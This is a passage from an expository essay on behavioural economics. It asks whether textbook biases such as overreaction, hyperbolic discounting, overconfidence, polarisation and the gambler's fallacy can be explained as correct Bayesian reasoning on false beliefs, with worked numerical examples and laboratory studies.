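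The test is also much weaker when evidence comes in fine grades. Suppose the inspector gives each car a score from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for sound cars and −1 for faulty ones. A score of 0.5 should move a dealer from 50% to 73%. A dealer who doubles the strength of the evidence (its effect on the logarithm of the odds) moves to 88%. Suppose this dealer is naive and makes the same forecast as somebody who updates correctly. A wrong model can still fit both the forecast and the updates, because every belief between 0 and 100% is possible under both. In this model, scores centre on +0.5 and −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the dealer treats a score of 0.5 as a correct updater would treat a score of 1. To expose the naive dealer, the observer would have to ask which scores the dealer expects, as well as which beliefs.

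Bohren and Hauser use these two kinds of data to divide bias into two parts. *Retrospective bias* is error in how people interpret evidence they already have, and *prospective bias* is error in what evidence they expect to see. One misspecified model can produce both, and they can have opposite effects on behavior. In one of their examples, a firm can adopt one of two technologies and pays to investigate each. The firm thinks the results are more precise than they are, so it expects too much from investigating the second technology, which on its own would make it search too much. But it also reads too much into a good result for the first technology, so it often stops too soon. The second effect is stronger, so the firm searches too little overall, and making it aware of its overreaction would hardly change what it does.

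### Updating more than once

A model that fits one reaction to evidence may not fit the next. Suppose the dealer who always moves three times as far as Bayes' rule requires has reached 80% after a pass, then takes the car to a second, equally reliable inspector. Bayes' rule gives 85.7% after another pass and 72.7% after a fail, so the dealer goes to 97.1% or 58.2%. Someone who applied Bayes' rule but thought that inspectors are right 80% of the time would go to 94.1% or 50%.

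A wrong model can also reproduce the dealer's second move, but it must differ from the one that reproduced the first. In this model, inspectors pass 68% of sound cars and 8% of faulty ones. To keep describing the dealer as a correct Bayesian, the observer must say that the dealer's opinion of inspectors depends on the dealer's current opinion of the car. Bohren and Hauser's definitions allow this, and it isn't absurd, since people judge experts partly by whether the experts agree with them. But an observer who insists on one fixed model can now rule out that the dealer is a correct Bayesian.

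No such test works on a dealer who multiplies the odds by four after every pass and divides them by four after every fail, because the 80% model fits that dealer perfectly, however many inspections there are. This is a problem for researchers because the most common way to measure overreaction, a regression David Grether introduced in 1980, assumes that people update the odds by a rule of this kind. When the data show that people overweight the evidence but weight their priors correctly, a single misspecified model can often explain the results equally well.

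Confirmation bias is easier to distinguish from correct updating on a wrong model. In a model by Rabin and Schrag (1999), people sometimes misread a signal that contradicts their current view as one that supports it. The wrong model that fits their updating has to change whenever they change sides. Bohren and Hauser add that people with this bias are inconsistent over time, because the model they expect to use later differs from the one they will use.

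### Distrust as a wrong model

Noor and Yang object that it is too easy to find *some* wrong model, and ask what observers would see if people had a particular reason for departing from the official one. Their reason is a lack of trust. When an agent hears that evidence comes from a source σ, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the mixture

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ,

where ρ is what the agent suspects the source might really be and τ is the degree of trust, from 0 to 1.

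Suppose we tell the dealer that the inspector is right 60% of the time, and the dealer half believes us (τ = 0.5). If the dealer suspects that the inspector may be tossing a coin, the mixture gives an accuracy of 55%, and the dealer seems to underreact. If the dealer suspects that the inspector never makes a mistake, the mixture gives an accuracy of 80%. This is a third explanation for the dealer who moves to 80% or 20%.

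Distrust makes a distinctive prediction about rare signals, unlike a wrong model chosen to fit the data. Under Bayes' rule with full trust, only the ratio of a signal's probabilities in different states matters. Suppose the inspector writes "exceptional" on 0.6% of sound cars and 0.4% of faulty ones. The ratio is the same as for a pass, so the remark should also move a trusting dealer to 60%. A distrustful dealer might suspect a careless inspector who passes half of all cars and writes "exceptional" on a tenth of them, whatever their condition. With τ = 0.5, this dealer goes to 55% after a pass but only to 50.5% after "exceptional", because such a rare remark is more likely to come from a careless inspector. Noor and Yang compare this to getting an email from a colleague who asks for money, a request so unusual that the reader suspects a scam.

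Noor and Yang prove that if people's choices have every property of Bayesian updating on their list except this one, the mixture formula describes their beliefs. Several well-known non-Bayesian rules keep this property and give up a different one, so an observer can distinguish them from distrust. The proof requires at least four states, and the observer has to see how people choose when the stated reliability of the source varies. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the description of the evidence.

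### When departing from Bayes' rule helps

In 1966, Robert Berk showed that a person who updates correctly by Bayes' rule but considers only false accounts of the evidence ends up believing whichever account is closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) built on this with the concept of Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which people choose what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the evidence that their choices produce as well as their wrong models allow. Unlike the grower who feared for the soil, who had no evidence against the belief, people in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may have plenty of evidence that their model is wrong, but no better account among the ones they consider.

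Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that a certain kind of underreaction can do better. Their agent's new belief is

(1 − γ) × (old belief) + γ × (belief that Bayes' rule would give),

and the weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n after n of them. They cite a review of experiments which found that people do underreact more when they have more observations.

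Suppose the dealer buys an electronic tester that flashes green or red. It flashes green two-thirds of the time for a sound car and one-third for a faulty one. The dealer misreads the manual and thinks it flashes green 10% of the time for sound cars and 90% for faulty ones. The dealer tests a sound car many times, so most flashes are green. A dealer who uses Bayes' rule becomes certain that the car is faulty. A dealer who uses the conservative rule settles at a probability of 7/24, or 29%, that it is sound, which is still too low but closer to the truth.

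The conservative dealer stops at 29% because that belief predicts the right share of green flashes, about two-thirds (0.29 × 10% + 0.71 × 90%). Bervoets and colleagues prove that, in general, a conservative agent's predictions approach the best that any mixture of its candidate models can make, while a Bayesian's predictions approach those of the best single candidate. In another of their examples, an agent wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated causes of good health. A mixture of models that each leave out the correlation between diet and sleep can still reproduce it, so the conservative agent learns to predict perfectly and the Bayesian doesn't.

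Conservative updating makes beliefs less accurate when the model is roughly right. If the dealer thinks that the tester flashes green for 90% of sound cars and 10% of faulty ones, a Bayesian learns that the car is sound, while the conservative dealer settles at a 17/24 probability, or 71%, that it is. Bervoets and colleagues find that in the long run the conservative rule brings people closer to the true state only if Bayes' rule would have led them to the wrong one.

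Other kinds of underreaction may not help at all. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, discusses a rule that raises the likelihood of the evidence to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the dealer would be about 55% confident after a pass instead of 60%. He notes that a behavioural economist would class this as an error, while some statisticians recommend it as protection against a wrong model. But Bervoets and colleagues show that, with a fixed set of candidate models, this rule eventually leads to the same belief as Bayes' rule, so the dealer with the misread manual would still become certain of the wrong answer, but more slowly.

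The conservative dealer's rule also gives the same beliefs as applying Bayes' rule to a model in which each flash has only a probability γ of depending on the car's condition. Bervoets and colleagues give a formula for this model, which changes with the dealer's current belief and with γ. The formula has the same form as Noor and Yang's mixture, with γ as the degree of trust.

### What it takes to call a pattern an error

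Researchers who say that somebody updated wrongly may mean that the person's beliefs are inconsistent with each other. This is true of a dealer who becomes more confident whatever the inspector finds, or who arrives at a belief they had thought they could never hold. Researchers can show this inconsistency without knowing how good the inspector really is, but they have to measure the dealer's actual prior, the signals the dealer thought possible and, in the second case, what the dealer expected to believe. Some experiments do so by eliciting people's whole distribution of beliefs.

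More often, researchers mean that the person's belief ended up further from or closer to the prior than the true reliability of the evidence justifies. The dealer's 80% is wrong in this sense, because the right answer is 60%. To call it an error of *updating*, researchers also have to show that the dealer accepted the 60% figure. Telling the dealer the figure is not quite enough, because the dealer may not believe it.

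As with the insurance buyers, people with a false belief need information, and people with a bias need help using it. But lessons in Bayes' rule could harm the conservative dealer who misread the manual. Unless somebody also corrects the misreading, a dealer who learns to update properly will go from giving the car a 29% chance of being sound to being certain that it isn't.

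## Known biases re-explained as reasonable beliefs

The overreacting car dealer was invented, but researchers have explained several textbook biases in the same way. They show that a pattern others had called irrational follows from correct reasoning on some belief. This shows that the belief could have produced the pattern, but not that anybody holds it. To find that out, we need to test a further case where the belief and the bias predict different behavior.

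### Impatience

Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a month, but would rather have $120 in thirteen months than $100 in twelve, even though the extra wait is a month in both cases. Someone who discounts *exponentially* takes the same percentage off a reward for every month of delay, so they would choose the same way both times. People's choices in experiments usually fit a *hyperbolic* curve better. On this curve, a reward delayed by t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

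Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, derived the hyperbolic curve from a belief about risk. His chooser doesn't mind waiting as such, but thinks that a promised reward may vanish before it arrives. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) set out the mathematics in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*:

1. Suppose the reward vanishes at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate. Its chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), so a person who knows λ discounts exponentially.
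2. The person doesn't know λ. Their prior over it is exponential with mean k, which makes small risks more likely than large ones: f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k).
3. The person averages the survival chance over this prior. The integral of (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) over all λ from 0 upwards is (1/k) / (1/k + t), which equals 1/(1 + kt).

The curve flattens because unreliable promises tend to fail early. If a promise has lasted a year, its maker is probably reliable, and one more month adds little risk. With k = 0.25 a month, $120 in a month is worth $96 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $100 in twelve months is worth $25 now and $120 in thirteen months is worth $28.24, so the person prefers to wait the extra month for the $120.

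Suppose twelve months pass and both promises still stand. A true hyperbolic discounter measures the delay from today. The $120 is again a month away and worth $96, so this person abandons the plan and takes the $100. Sozou's chooser, by contrast, has a year of evidence that the promise is sound. Their average estimate of the hazard has dropped from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the $120 is worth about $113 to them and they wait for it as planned.

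| | $100 now or $120 in a month | $100 in 12 months or $120 in 13 | The second offer again, 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the hazard is 0.25 | Takes $100 | Prefers $100 | Takes $100 |
| Unsure of the hazard, updates by Bayes' rule | Takes $100 | Prefers $120 | Waits for $120 |
| True hyperbolic discounter | Takes $100 | Prefers $120 | Takes $100 |

This doesn't depend on the numbers. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving until t. At the start, the later reward is worth (120 × S(13)) / (100 × S(12)) = 1.13 times as much as the earlier one. After s months without a failure, Bayes' rule divides both survival chances by S(s), which cancels. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that people who update by Bayes' rule and discount waiting itself exponentially keep to their plans whatever they believe about the hazard. They seem less impatient about distant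 delays exactly when they think the hazard falls over time.

So an observer has to question the same person on two different dates. Halevy wrote that every experiment he knew of had asked all its questions on a single date, when the two accounts predict the same answers. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) had people choose again later.

People often seem to reverse their preferences in everyday life. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) borrows an example in which people in February would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but put it off as 1 April approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's account can't explain this, and that his chooser should become *more* determined to keep to the plan because the estimated hazard keeps falling. The gap in value does grow, from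 about $3 to $13 in the $120 example, but the ratio stays at 1.13 because the chooser allowed for a year of good news when making the plan.

Even a reversal doesn't prove that a person has a bias. Dasgupta and Maskin show that reversing can be the best policy when rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one bush. Raspberries worth 100 calories should ripen on day 10 and blackberries worth 125 on day 15, but each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before that. Crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard of 0.1 a day. At the outset the raspberries are worth 50 calories on average and the blackberries 56, partly because the blackberries may well be early. If neither crop has ripened before day 10, much of the chance of early blackberries has gone. The raspberries are now worth 100 and the blackberries 87, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

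A reversal therefore counts against the belief about vanishing rewards that Sozou proposes, but it could still come from a belief that rewards may arrive early. Applying that second belief to the tax return would require explaining what early arrival means there.

Another way to test Sozou's account is to ask people how likely they think they are to get the money. As *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, his assumptions leave no room for a dislike of waiting, so the stated chances should account for all of the discounting, and someone who fully trusts the payer shouldn't discount at all. Collins, in *Evolution and irrationality*, objects that payment was nearly certain in many of the experiments. He considers the reply that people inherited the habit of discounting from more dangerous times, but thinks it sounds like a just-so story.

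### Overconfidence

In a study by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants thought they drove more safely than the median driver. At most half of any group can be above its median, so this seems to prove that many of them were wrong.

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that people are not proven overconfident just because most of them rate themselves above average. An example from their 2007 working paper, *Overconfidence?*, can be worked through with 90 drivers, of whom 30 have high skill, 30 medium and 30 low. At first, nobody knows their own skill. Over some period, none of the high-skilled drivers has an accident, but 40% of the medium-skilled and 80% of the low-skilled do.

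| | High skill | Medium skill | Low skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 30 | 18 | 6 | 54 |
| Accident | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

Each of the 54 drivers with a clean record has a 30/54 chance, or 56%, of being in the top third. All of them, 60% of the drivers, should therefore rate themselves above average. Twenty-four of them are no better than medium, but none has misjudged the evidence.

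The share of people who reasonably rate themselves above average can go much higher. Suppose 100 people take a test and the examiner tells only the person who came last. The other 99 each have a 50/99 chance of being in the top half, just over 50%, so they should all rate themselves above average. If the examiner instead tells only the winner, the other 99 should rate themselves below average. People do tend to rate themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, and Benoît and Dubra count both patterns as consistent with correct updating.

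Correct updating can explain only a limited amount of apparent overconfidence, because the beliefs of correct updaters must average out to the truth. Suppose a share x of the population give themselves at least an even chance of being in the top p. The average chance people give themselves must equal p, and this group alone contributes at least x/2, so x can't exceed 2p. For the top half, 2p is 100%, so a survey asking people whether they are in the top half can't show overconfidence by itself. For the top 30%, the limit is 60%. If 80% of drivers gave themselves at least an even chance of being in that group, some of them would have to be overestimating their chances.

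The researcher also has to know what people mean by their rank. Benoît and Dubra describe a woman who is unsure of her reaction time and could reasonably place herself in the sixth, seventh or eighth decile of the population, depending on whether she uses the mean, the median or the most likely value of her beliefs. The limit of 2p applies only if people use the median, so it is safer to have them bet on their rank or state their chances directly.

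Benoît and Dubra don't claim that people are free of overconfidence, and they later found some in work with Moore. *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?* reports two experiments with easy quizzes in which people rated themselves more highly than a rational population interested only in money could.

But breaking the limit doesn't separate a bias from a false belief, because the limit assumes that people start with an accurate picture of the population and of what the evidence means. Suppose drivers think that the top third never have accidents and that everyone else has a 90% chance of one, when everyone's chance is actually 10%. Nine in ten drivers will have a clean record, and by Bayes' rule each of them will conclude they have an 83% chance of being in the top third. That is far more people than the limit allows, though all of them reasoned correctly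 from false beliefs about accident rates.

### Belief polarisation

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards the supporters believed more strongly that it deters crime, and the opponents believed it less. Psychologists have often treated this as a clear case of irrationality because both groups had read the same evidence.

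By Bayes' rule, evidence strengthens a belief if the evidence is more probable when the belief is true than when it is false. Two people who agree on those probabilities must change their beliefs in the same direction, whatever they believed at first. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that people can disagree about those probabilities because of some third factor. Their example is an unfinished chess game in which white is winning. If Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, seeing the board should raise Alice's opinion of Smith and Bob's opinion of Jones.

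For the death penalty, the third factor might be what most experts think. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it does not deter crime, and he too is 80% sure that most experts disagree with him. Both believe that when most experts are right, a study reaches the correct answer 90% of the time, but that when most experts are wrong, their prejudices interfere and a study is correct only half the time.

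Two studies then conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 50% of the time if they are wrong. So when the studies conflict, both readers conclude that the experts are probably wrong. Alice takes this as evidence for deterrence, and her belief in it rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob takes it as evidence against, and his belief falls from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues also give an account that doesn't involve experts. Suppose Alice thinks the effect is most likely very strong, and the two studies find a very strong effect and a very weak one. At least one study must be misleading, and given her prior, it is probably the one that found a weak effect. She discounts it, and the other study then strengthens her belief. Lord and his co-authors accepted that distrusting a surprising study is reasonable. They objected to using evidence discounted in this way to strengthen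 the belief that had justified discounting it, but Bayes' rule can require this.

These accounts fit most of the original data, including the finding that both groups usually moved in the same direction after reading a single study. The exception is that supporters who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced after the unfavourable one, although the original report gave too little information to show whether this was chance. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out that participants held the beliefs in either account, and so can't establish that anyone was irrational.

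If the accounts are right, changing what people believe about the third factor should change the direction in which they revise their views. Someone who always defends their existing view would become more certain whatever they believed about that factor. Jern and colleagues found some support for their prediction in an experiment, though many participants didn't respond as Bayes' rule requires.

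The philosopher Kevin Dorst makes a different objection in *Rational Polarization*. He argues that explanations like this one don't account for how *predictable* polarisation is. Like the car dealer before an inspection, Alice can't expect the evidence to make her more confident on average. On the assumptions above, she gives a 40% chance to a conflicting pair of studies, which would raise her confidence to 88%, a 30% chance to two favourable studies, which would raise it to 96%, and a 30% chance to two unfavourable ones, which would lower it to 54%. These average to the 80% she started with. Yet people can often tell which way their opinions will drift, such as when they join a group whose members mostly share one political view. Dorst, who repeats the point in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, thinks this shows that the standard Bayesian account of rationality is too strict, rather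 than that these people are irrational.

A researcher who knows that Alice is wrong about the experts may be able to predict how her opinion will drift, even if she updates correctly given her false belief. But if Alice herself expects to end up more convinced on average, she is not a standard Bayesian, whatever she believes about the studies.

### The gambler's fallacy

After three heads in a row, many people expect a tail, although a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails. Psychologists traditionally attribute this to a bias in which people expect even a short run of tosses to look like a long one, with heads and tails in balance.

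Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, trace the error to people's experience of chance. People see only a limited number of coin tosses, and in a short stretch of tosses HHHT is more likely to appear than HHHH. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, four contain HHHT (HHHTH, HHHTT, HHHHT and THHHT) and only three contain HHHH (HHHHH, HHHHT and THHHH). In twenty tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is 75%, against 48% for HHHH.

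HHHH and HHHT occur equally often on average, but occurrences of HHHH can overlap. Five heads in a row contain it twice, so it comes in clumps with longer gaps between them. After three heads, someone waiting for HHHT who gets another head still needs only a tail, while someone waiting for HHHH who gets a tail has to start again. The average wait is 16 tosses for HHHT and 30 for HHHH.

A person who remembers only whether each sequence turned up will therefore believe, correctly, that they meet HHHT more often than HHHH. But that belief doesn't justify a bet on tails after three heads. *Corrections and clarifications*, a blog post on the theory, says a gambler is likely to meet HHHT before HHHH, which is not quite right, because both sequences begin with three heads and the next toss is equally likely to complete either one. The gambler applies a true belief about stretches of tosses to a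 single toss, where it doesn't hold, so part of the mistake is still in the reasoning.

Sun, Tweney and Wang criticised this treatment of the gambler's fallacy in 2010. In their reply, *Why three heads are a better bet than four*, Hahn and Warren say they are claiming that the fallacy is a less serious error than it first appears, given people's actual experience, which is a weaker claim than that the gambler is right.

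The two explanations differ over sequences such as HHTT. It has two heads and two tails, so people who expect balance should find it more typical of a fair coin than HHHT. But neither sequence can overlap with itself, so both have the same 75% chance of turning up in twenty tosses, and experience gives no reason to prefer either. The experience account also implies that the error should depend on how many tosses people see at a time and how many they can remember. Farmer, Warren and Hahn put the role of experience to the test in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*

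## Laboratory experiments that change or measure beliefs

Correct information about theft would change what buyer A pays for bicycle insurance, but not what buyer B pays. Researchers can use this difference in the laboratory by setting the odds themselves, giving some participants different evidence from others, or asking people what they believe. In each case, they learn about beliefs from something other than the choices they want to explain.

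Changing a belief can show that it affects a choice, but not that it explains what people do outside the laboratory. For example, people might wait longer for a reward when someone gives them good reason to expect it, but usually give up early because they lack self-control.

### Children and broken promises

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow straight away or wait for an adult to come back and then have two. Waiting makes sense only for a child who expects the second marshmallow to arrive, yet psychologists have often treated waiting time as a measure of self-control, partly because children who waited longer later got higher SAT scores.

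Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) changed that expectation in *Rational snacking*. They randomly split 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, into two equal groups. Before the marshmallow test, a researcher twice asked each child to wait for something better, first for new art supplies instead of worn crayons and then for large stickers instead of one small one. In one group she came back each time with what she had promised, and in the other she came back both times with nothing and apologised.

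Children who had met the reliable researcher waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds before tasting the marshmallow, while the others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the unreliable group. In earlier studies, which used a slightly different procedure and gave children no such evidence of the adult's reliability, children waited about six minutes.

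Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more self-control, so the researcher's conduct probably made the difference. To check whether it did so by upsetting the children, Kidd and colleagues had coders time the children's smiles and rate how contented they looked during the first 30 seconds of waiting, while a computer program measured their fidgeting. They found no systematic difference between the groups, though with 14 children in each they could easily have missed a small one.

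*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* provides better evidence against the mood explanation. Some children in the study experienced failed commitments that still led to a good outcome. They waited 394 seconds on average, compared with 535 seconds for children who experienced failed commitments with bad outcomes and 734 seconds for the baseline group. If disappointment were the only cause, the children with good outcomes should have waited about as long as the baseline group.

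A broken promise may also change how obliged a child feels to do what the adult asks. The same problem affects *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, in which five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. The promise may have made them expect the partner to wait, or made them feel that they owed it to the partner to wait too. Having a different adult run the marshmallow test would help, because a child who no longer wants to please the first researcher has no reason to resent the second. But children might reasonably conclude that none of the researchers keep promises, so a short wait would still be hard to interpret.

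Kidd and colleagues argue that it is too early to attribute most of the differences between children in the original tests to self-control, though they don't claim that it is irrelevant. Some of those children, they argue, may have had good reason to doubt adults. To find out how many did, researchers would need to measure what children expect before anyone makes or breaks a promise.

### Learning how long to wait

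The children had only two broken promises as evidence. *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) reports an experiment at a New Jersey shopping mall that gave adults much more. Each of the 40 participants had ten minutes to earn money by waiting for lights to go out. Each light paid 15 cents when it went out, but participants could give up at any moment, take 1 cent and start again with a new light.

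For 20 participants, the light stayed on for between 0 and 12 seconds, with every length equally likely. Someone who had already waited 8 seconds had at most 4 more to wait, so giving up was always a mistake. For the other 20, half the delays were under 3.6 seconds, but a quarter were between 15.9 and 90 seconds. After waiting 3.6 seconds, they had an even chance of waiting at least another 12, and the best policy was to give up after about 2 seconds.

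Nobody told the participants any of this, but they learned it quickly. McGuire and Kable estimated how much of the first 11 seconds each person was willing to wait. The median was 9.73 seconds in the group that should have been patient and 3.34 seconds in the group that should not have been. The difference remained when the researchers counted only the lights for which a participant had waited at least a second. People in the second group therefore often started to wait and then gave up, which an observer who didn't know about the delays might have called weakness of will.

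A long wait is discouraging here because it suggests that the light is one of the slow ones, whereas it was encouraging for Sozou's chooser. An observer therefore has to know which kind of uncertainty a person faces to judge whether changing their mind is rational.

Participants in either group could expect to earn at most about $11.25. The patient group earned a median of $10.69, but the other group earned only $7.29, and several of its members kept waiting far too long. McGuire and Kable suggest several reasons, including prior beliefs about the delays, a particular liking for the 15-cent rewards and a wish to look consistent. They did not measure what participants believed about the delays, so they could not tell which was right. Participants may also have learned by trial and error that giving up paid well, without forming any belief about how long the light would last.

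McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, again found that people adjusted how long they waited to the delays they experienced. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* replicated this and found that stress made no difference. However, in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants gave up sooner after a drink containing calories. The drink gave them no information about the delay, so a change in how long people wait doesn't always mean that their beliefs about the delay have changed.

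### Asking the same people again

To find out whether impatient people abandon their plans, a researcher has to question them on two dates. Halevy (2015) did this in *Time Consistency* with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He analysed the answers of 117 students in his main experiment and 59 in a second one with different incentives.

The students chose between $100 at one date and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later, and made the same choices with amounts a tenth as large. Halevy worked out the least a student would accept for waiting a week from the amount at which the student switched to the later payment. At the start, he measured this for a week's wait beginning immediately and for one beginning four weeks later (five in the second experiment). When that later date arrived, he measured it again for a week's wait beginning immediately.

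These measurements test three properties. A student's preferences are *stationary* if the first two amounts are equal, which means that a week's delay matters as much to the student now as in a month. They are *time consistent* if the second and third are equal, which means that the student keeps to the plan. They are *time invariant* if the first and third are equal, which means that the student answers "now or in a week?" the same way on any date. Any two properties imply the third.

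Many researchers had assumed time invariance without testing it. If it holds, anyone who is more impatient about today than about next month will change their plans. Halevy found that at least half the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the students who were not time consistent also had stationary preferences. The table shows the rough proportions this implies if exactly half the students were time consistent. The amounts in it are invented for illustration.

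| Type of student | A week from now, asked today | A week from next month, asked today | A week from now, asked next month | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and consistent | $102 | $102 | $102 | 37.5% |
| Consistent only | $105 | $102 | $102 | 12.5% |
| Stationary only | $102 | $102 | $105 | 25% |
| Neither | $105 | $102 | $105 | 25% |

A researcher who asked only on the first day would suspect the second and fourth types of being unable to keep to a plan, but on these figures a third of them keep to it. The researcher would also miss the third type, who make up half the people whose choices change.

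Sozou's chooser belongs to the second type. One possible explanation Halevy gives for this type is the risk that a later payment won't arrive. He had tried to make the later payments seem safe by running the experiment in weekly classes, where students knew they would see the experimenters again. For the third type, he suggests that students may not foresee when they will be short of money. A student who gets an unexpected bill next month has good reason to want the $100 right away, whatever they planned.

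*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that new information could explain even what looks like clear evidence of people failing to keep to their plans. It discusses a 1998 study by Read and van Leeuwen in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when they got a surprise chance to choose again. For example, someone might know that on 80% of days they will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and that on the other 20% they will feel sick of rich food and prefer the healthy one by 5. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2), so they choose it. When the day comes they will usually switch to the unhealthy one, and both choices are right given what they know at the time.

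Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as hours of work, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Roughly, a researcher can then rule out that a person is time-consistent only if the person prefers one option to another in advance and reverses that preference *every* time, and such data are rare. The result also shows that changes of plan alone cannot reveal false beliefs about the future, such as underestimating how long a job will take.

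People who pay to restrict their own later choices are not time-consistent in Strack and Taubinsky's sense, because a consistent person would have no reason to give up options. Researchers can also watch the same person revise several plans. If a stable trait such as weak self-control caused the revisions, that person should revise in the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky report that, in recent data, stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation, which suggests that changing circumstances matter a great deal.

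### Betting on one's own rank

People's beliefs about themselves are harder for an experimenter to set, but a bet can measure them. In quiz experiments by Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), participants chose between a prize that depended on their rank in the quiz and a prize they had a stated chance of winning.

The bet allows a stricter test than asking who thinks they are in the top half. Suppose people choose between a bet that pays a prize if they score in the top half on the quiz and a lottery that pays the same prize with a 60% chance. Someone who cares only about the prize should bet on the quiz only if they think their chance of being in the top half is at least 60%. If beliefs average out to the true 50%, at most 83% of people (50/60) can make that bet.

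The condition about money matters because some people enjoy betting on themselves. A person who thinks they have a 55% chance might still bet on the quiz, and the experimenter would then overestimate their confidence. Like the drivers, participants could also misjudge everyone else. After an easy quiz, someone who got 18 answers out of 20 may not realise that most people did just as well, and so bet too readily on their own score. Giving participants the scores of a few previous quiz-takers would show how much of the confidence comes from that mistake.

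### Whole distributions of belief

When people report a belief as a single number, researchers may be unable to tell even one bias from another. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) therefore asked people how sure they were as well as what they believed. Each of his 88 participants completed 30 tasks about an urn that a computer picked at random from a set of 99. The first urn held 1 red ball in 100, the second held 2, and so on up to 99. Participants saw one to three draws from the chosen urn and reported their beliefs about its share of red balls, then saw three, five or seven more draws and reported again. They reported by moving two sliders, one for the expected share and one for their uncertainty, which together shaped a curve on the screen.

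To see why the uncertainty matters, suppose that the first two balls are red, and that the next five are three red and two blue. Five of the seven balls are red, so if every draw gets equal weight, the most likely share of red balls is 71%. One participant gives the new draws twice the weight they deserve (*overinference*), while another gives the earlier belief half the weight it deserves (*base-rate neglect*).

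| How the participant updates | Draws this is equivalent to | Most likely share of red | Standard deviation of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5 red in 7 | 71% | 14.9 points |
| Doubles the weight of the new draws | 8 red in 12 | 67% | 12.4 points |
| Halves the weight of the earlier belief | 4 red in 6 | 67% | 16.1 points |

The two biased participants have the same best guess, but the first is more certain than a correct updater and the second is less certain.

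Gonzalez-Fernandez first classified participants using a model with only these two kinds of error, then added others one family at a time. In half of the tasks, participants earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, so he could look for wishful thinking. He also looked for what he called the hot-hand fallacy, which was giving extra weight to the new draws when the last three were the same colour. A run of red balls is evidence for a red urn, but no stronger than the same number of red balls in any other order.

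Adding these explanations changed some of the classifications. When he allowed for runs, 75 of 143 classifications of overinference disappeared. Many people who had seemed to overreact to evidence in general were overreacting to runs. Across all the comparisons, adding another family of biases removed 32.5% of the classifications of overinference, 7.2% of those of the hot-hand fallacy and 1.9% of those of base-rate neglect. In the full model, about 65% of participants showed the hot-hand fallacy, 31% base-rate neglect and 27% overinference.

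The full model left only one participant without a label, compared with 15 in the simple one. Some of the extra labels could be due to chance, because the full model tests for more biases. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level, even a perfect updater would have a 46% chance of getting at least one label. Gonzalez-Fernandez repeated the comparison with a threshold twelve times as strict, and the hot-hand fallacy and base-rate neglect remained stable. His regressions for the group as a whole explained less than 1% of the variation in the beliefs people built. He attributes this to people having different biases.

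The method distinguishes updating errors from each other, but not from false beliefs. A participant who suspects that the computer shows runs as a hint, and updates correctly on that suspicion, would also give runs too much weight and be given the hot-hand label. Gonzalez-Fernandez acknowledges that his numbers describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, not why. To find out why, he would have to ask participants how they think the draws work.

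### Taking the risk away

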